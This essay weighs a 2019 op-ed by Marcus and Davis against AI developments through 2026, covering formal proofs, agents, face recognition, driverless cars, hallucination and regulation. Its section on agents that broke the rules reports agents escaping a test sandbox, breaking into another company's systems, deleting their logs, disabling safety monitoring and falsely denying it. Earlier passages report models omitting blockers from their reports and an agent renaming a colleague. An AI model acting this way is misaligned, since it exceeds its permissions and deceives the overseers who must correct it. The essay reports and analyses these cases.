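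In an earlier attempt on the hypothesis, people had contributed much less. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of itself check its work, while the people in charge did little more than tell it to keep going. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it produced a new partial result about the zeros, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product. This shows that Claude could do original work with little guidance, though not that it could have proved the full hypothesis that way.

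Lean can fill in some routine steps, but it was essential mainly because it rejects mistakes. Such checking matters a great deal when a written version of the proof runs past 250,000 pages. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed a retraction, while several without one had. Marcus is right that a symbolic checker made these systems much more trustworthy.

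Mathlib is also the best argument for the tradition Davis came from. It is a huge body of knowledge that people wrote down in explicit form, and unlike CYC it has clearly been useful. But Claude's formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem alone runs to 13 million lines of Lean, over five times Mathlib's length. Claude was following a known human proof, and Anthropic says that people otherwise gave it only occasional high-level instructions. Mathlib also lacks everyday knowledge. It defines many kinds of mathematical space but contains nothing about cheese graters or what happens when someone drops a bottle.

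Six months earlier, in May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős without using Lean. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a square grid give roughly n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. As n grows, the fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

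Nine mathematicians verified the argument and wrote a shorter version. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) records that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to improve the explanation. Formal versions in Lean, a proof checker, came later. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes one of 14,831 lines, which takes two earlier theorems as given, and mentions another of about 33,000 lines. OpenAI may have used a proof checker when it trained the model, but the model did not need one to correct this proof while writing it.

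This weakens the suggestion that the progress came mostly from Lean, but not Marcus's doubt about other fields. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once in October 2026, Marcus (2026) complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the company had disclosed neither the method nor the failure rate. He wrote that the system might be a step towards general intelligence or only a clever use of Lean and artificial training data. Williams (2026) also thought, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

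The comparison with Deep Blue goes too far, since Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude also writes software and answers questions on almost any subject. But reinforcement learning works best where a program can grade the answers, and a program that grades wedding plans is much harder to write.

### The forecast about agents

In January 2025, Marcus and Davis made a forecast about such practical work. They wrote that AI agents "will not work well until major progress is made in common sense", and that this progress might require a completely different approach to AI. They cited TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that gave agents 175 tasks in a simulated company, such as arranging meetings and analyzing spreadsheets. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5, completed 24% of the tasks.

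Davis and Marcus were more interested in how the agents failed. One agent had to write to answer.docx and filled it with plain text, because the instructions didn't say it had to be a Word document. Another couldn't find the person it needed on the company's chat system, so it changed another user's name to that person's.

By 2026 agents were doing much larger jobs, at least in mathematics. According to Anthropic, dozens of Claude agents worked together for 11 days to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, defining concepts and proving theorems that they then used to prove harder ones. This counts against the forecast in one field, but it is weak evidence about office work, because Lean rejects a faulty proof, while an agent that renames a colleague may get no warning.

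The forecast is hard to score because the op-ed defined neither "work well" nor "major progress". If agents succeed, Marcus and Davis can say that common sense must have improved. By April 2026 Marcus found Claude Code "genuinely impressive", but said it still made plenty of mistakes and couldn't be trusted.

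## Has AI become trustworthy, and would understanding have made it so?

Marcus and Davis opened the op-ed with three reasons to distrust AI. Tesla cars on Autopilot had run into stopped vehicles, an Amazon face-recognition program had mistaken members of Congress for people in arrest photos, and an Amazon hiring program had discriminated against women. These faults had quite different causes, but Marcus and Davis treated them all as the result of one weakness, which they thought a grasp of time, space and causality would help to fix.

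### The two Amazon programs

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran the face-recognition test in July 2018. It used Rekognition, a service that Amazon was selling to police forces, to compare all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. Rekognition scores the similarity of two faces and reports a match if the score passes a threshold, which the ACLU left at the default of 80%. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members. Nearly 40% of them were people of color, who held about a fifth of the seats.

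Amazon replied that the default setting of 80% was too low for police work, for which it recommended 99%. It said it had repeated the test at 99% with about thirty times as many faces and found no false matches. The ACLU's test still showed that a police force might get false matches if it never changed the default.

The program misidentified one member of Congress in 19, partly because the search was so large. Comparing 535 faces with 25,000 others makes about 13.4 million pairs, so if each of the 28 misidentified members had one false match, the program was wrong about only one pair in 480,000.

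The program mistook similar faces for each other, and its lack of a grasp of time, space or causality explains little of that error. The obvious remedies are a higher threshold for declaring a match, more varied training photos and a person who checks the result. Common sense could help with the checking, since anyone who saw a senator's name beside an arrest photo would suspect a mistake. But police mostly use such programs to identify strangers, about whom the checker has no background knowledge.

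The hiring program had a different fault. Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon's engineers had trained it on ten years of job applications, most of them from men. The program learned to mark down applications that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those from graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers corrected for those terms but could not be sure the program would not find other ways to discriminate, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters had never used the program to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

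Amazon's hiring program learned a real pattern from biased records. A causal model might have helped, because it could represent the possibility that Amazon had hired mostly men for reasons other than ability. But a machine with a perfect causal model would still favor men if it were asked to predict whom Amazon would hire and Amazon favored men. Somebody has to make the value judgment that the old preference was wrong.

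### Cars that hit what is in front of them

The Tesla case fits the op-ed's diagnosis best. According to Fortune (2022), by June 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was examining 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency vehicles or trucks with warning signs. The crashes had injured 15 people and killed one.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use, and found a pattern of avoidable crashes into hazards that an attentive driver would have seen. When it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system in foreseeable ways. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do. By then Tesla had recalled every car equipped with Autopilot. According to NHTSA, Tesla agreed in its own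 report that the warnings and controls were in some circumstances inadequate for a system that needs constant supervision.

The regulator's remedy was to keep drivers watching the road, which does not explain why the software missed the hazards. A later investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more ambitious but still driver-supervised system, comes closer to explaining this. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine incidents, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. The software often failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or warned the driver only just before the crash. In further crashes identified from Tesla's responses, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

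Losing track of a vehicle is the kind of mistake Marcus and Davis had in mind. A driver who knows that a car hidden by glare is still there slows down. But understanding that objects persist would not help with a vehicle the software never detected. A simpler system that detects when the cameras are failing might also be enough in some cases. Tesla told the regulator that its updated version of such a system might have affected three of the nine incidents.

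In March 2026 NHTSA moved this investigation to a more serious stage, covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. Its findings do not provide a crash rate because they do not include miles driven, and NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden some crashes. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths from federal filings, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them.

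Driverless cars have a much better record where a company has published the miles as well as the crashes. Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
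| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, so outsiders can check them. Waymo also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that human drivers do not report to the police, an adjustment that works in its favor. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

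The figure for serious crashes depends on very few events. Waymo had about three, while the human rate predicts 58. The comparison covers five urban areas, and the human rate leaves out freeways. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. The results are therefore little evidence of how safely the cars would drive on a country road in snow.

Waymo's advantage also varies with the type of crash. It had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. The front-to-rear category is the closest to the op-ed's example of stopped vehicles, though it includes crashes in which a Waymo car was hit from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes involving driverless and human-driven cars, using reports from every company that files them. It cannot give crash rates, but its results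 are consistent with the earlier research on Waymo's first 56.7 million miles.

Nothing published about Waymo suggests that its cars have the general common sense that Marcus and Davis wanted. The cars do use both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Marcus and Davis recommended this combination in an excerpt from *Rebooting AI* printed in The Economist, so that one could make up for the failings of the other. Tesla relies on cameras alone, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has dismissed lidar as unnecessary, Newsday reported in March 2026. Lidar alone can't explain Waymo's record, because the two companies also differ in where their cars drive and whether a person is supposed to be watching.

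### Can people rely on what language models write?

Few people used chatbots in 2019, so the op-ed does not mention their best-known fault, stating falsehoods with confidence. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025) measured this fault with a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost every question and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of all questions and answered 26% of all questions incorrectly. The questions were deliberately hard, so neither figure is an error rate for everyday use, and both models are now well behind the best.

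The newer model answered 22% of the questions correctly, against 24% for the older one, so it did not know more, but it made far fewer false statements because it guessed less. OpenAI says models guess because most tests give credit for a right answer and none for "I don't know". This fault, at least, depends a good deal on how developers train and grade models, and they can reduce it without giving a model any new understanding of the world.

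Leaving out bad news is a related fault, and it matters more when a model does long tasks unattended. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. Extra instructions in OpenAI's Codex agent substantially reduced these omissions. The models were as capable as any on sale, so greater ability had not made their reports more complete.

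### The argument about harm

The op-ed says that a machine with the right concepts would make worries like Bostrom's "go away". Its argument has four steps:

1. A machine that calculates only correlations cannot form the idea of harm.
2. A machine that knows about time, space and causality can form it.
3. People can therefore give such a machine a general instruction not to cause harm.
4. The machine will follow that instruction as people meant it, so they need not fear it.

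Marcus and Davis state the first three more or less outright. They never argue for the fourth, although the conclusion depends on it.

Bostrom's paper-clip machine is a challenge to that fourth step. In the op-ed's version, the machine "doesn't know when to stop", as if it lacked knowledge. But in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes machines that may understand people very well. One has the goal of making as many paper clips as possible, and nothing in that goal gives it a reason to stop. Another has the goal of making a fixed number, say a million. If it reasons in probabilities, it can never be certain that it has reached a million, so it may go on counting and checking with every resource it can get.

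Such a machine might know that its designers didn't want this, but the knowledge wouldn't change its behavior, because its goal doesn't include their wishes. A better grasp of cause and effect would make it more dangerous, since it could plan better. This thought experiment assumes a machine with a single fixed goal, which today's language models don't obviously have. It therefore can't show that disaster is likely, only that the fourth step doesn't follow from the other three.

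Marcus and Davis could reply that people should give the machine a better goal, such as Asimov's first law. Asimov's own stories are about how hard that is. In "Runaround" (1942), a robot on Mercury has a casually worded order to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Its duty to obey conflicts with its duty to protect itself, so it circles the pool at the distance where the two balance, while the men who need the selenium face death. In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot knows that the truth would hurt people's feelings and counts this as harm, so it tells them comforting lies, which hurt them much more.

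Asimov's robots have no trouble with time, space or ordinary causes. Their problems are about what counts as harm and which rule should win when two conflict. In "Liar!", the trouble arises because the robot has a wider idea of harm than its makers planned for. Fiction is not evidence about real machines, but Marcus and Davis chose Asimov's law as one example of a general instruction, so it is fair to examine how the law works in the stories. There, it shows how hard it is to define harm and rank rules more than it shows how to do either.

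In their book, Marcus and Davis treat understanding as only one of several requirements, and they say that laws and industry standards should mandate good engineering. Engineers who expect an elevator to carry half a ton make sure that it can carry five tons, and Marcus and Davis complained that nobody could yet offer a similar guarantee for machine learning. In the interview printed with the excerpt, Marcus added that a robot like Rosie would have to recognize the value of human life before it left the factory. The Economist quotes him as saying that society would have to "mandate some set of innate values". This requirement supplies part of what the fourth step lacks, and by adding it Marcus concedes that knowing what harm is differs from caring about it.

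### Agents that broke the rules

In 2019 Marcus did not expect machines to try to gain an advantage over people, because they "follow the programs that guide them". By 2026 companies were reporting agents that did things nobody had asked for. Brangham and Norris, of PBS News, reported on 31 August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped a supposedly sealed test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Some of the agents tried to delete the records of what they had done.

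In a PBS interview about the case, Marcus read out a message from the agents' own records that described the attack and then said, "This is arguably unauthorized." He blamed OpenAI for not monitoring its agents for such messages. He also repeated the op-ed's diagnosis, saying that people can't just tell such systems not to harm humans or steal credentials, because the systems don't comprehend what they are doing.

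The message is hard to reconcile with that diagnosis. The agents had correctly described what was wrong with their own conduct, and the attack went ahead anyway. If we judge a machine's understanding by what it can do, these agents understood enough to recognize a probable breach of the rules, and the failure came afterwards. Marcus could answer that writing the word "unauthorized" doesn't prove they understood it. He may be right, but then the safety claim can't be tested until somebody builds the kind of machine he has in mind.

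OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Four days later it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said that this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

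The nineteen cases don't measure how often agents misbehave, since agents must have carried out vastly more tasks without incident. But the cases do undermine the idea that a machine able to describe harm will refrain from it, because language models can discuss theft, deception and injury at length and can usually explain what is wrong with them.

Some research from Anthropic is more encouraging for Marcus and Davis. Kutasov and colleagues' *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) compared ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training a model on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on the test, but not its behavior in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a very different task from the test, reduced its own misbehavior on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement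 of how the model should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

Teaching models reasons therefore carried over to new situations better than drilling them did, which is roughly what someone who believes understanding matters would predict. But the lessons covered ethics, not space or causality, and the models learned them from data. The effect also has limits. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training, which aims to make a model act as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly".

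### Restrict the machines or rebuild them

Marcus and Davis saw only two options, to greatly restrict the machines or to change the approach, and wrote that "anything else would be too risky". On the whole, developers and the US government did neither. Developers kept deep learning at the center of their systems, added tools, and gave the systems more freedom.

Waymo is closer to the first option, since its cars do one job on streets that it has mapped. Tesla went further on 3 September 2026, when it began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, the regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the cars met federal safety standards, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). For AI in general, the US government relied heavily on the companies. On 29 September, President Trump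 announced an accord under which they would police themselves, according to PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026). Many of the executives at the meeting had called for a slowdown after the incidents with agents.

Marcus thought this inadequate. PBS News titled its interview with him that evening *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). He had wanted outside control for years. In 2024, GeekWire reported, he proposed an approval process for risky new kinds of AI, modeled on the one for drugs.

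Marcus's position in September 2026 was stricter than the accord but milder than some proposals in Congress. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed a bill that would permanently ban research into superhuman AI. He thought it would leave the United States behind and neglect the harms AI was already doing. He wanted a federal AI agency and was open to a temporary pause, perhaps of several years. He also praised Anthony Aguirre's proposal to let developers build more powerful general systems only after showing an independent authority that they could control them.

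Two weeks later, in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) responded to investors who argued that the threat of lawsuits would make regulation unnecessary. He argued that aviation has both liability and regulation, and needs both. He had told the Senate in 2023 that a lawsuit can take a decade or more, and that existing laws left gaps because legislators wrote them long before AI. His objection is strong where harm spreads quickly, since compensation years later does little to prevent it.

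In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (10 October 2026), Marcus called on the government to withdraw such agents from sale until developers could fix them, as it would a car with defective brakes. He was writing after Anthropic disclosed a serious incident with its own agents. A recall would apply the op-ed's first option, restricting what AI is allowed to do, to these agents.
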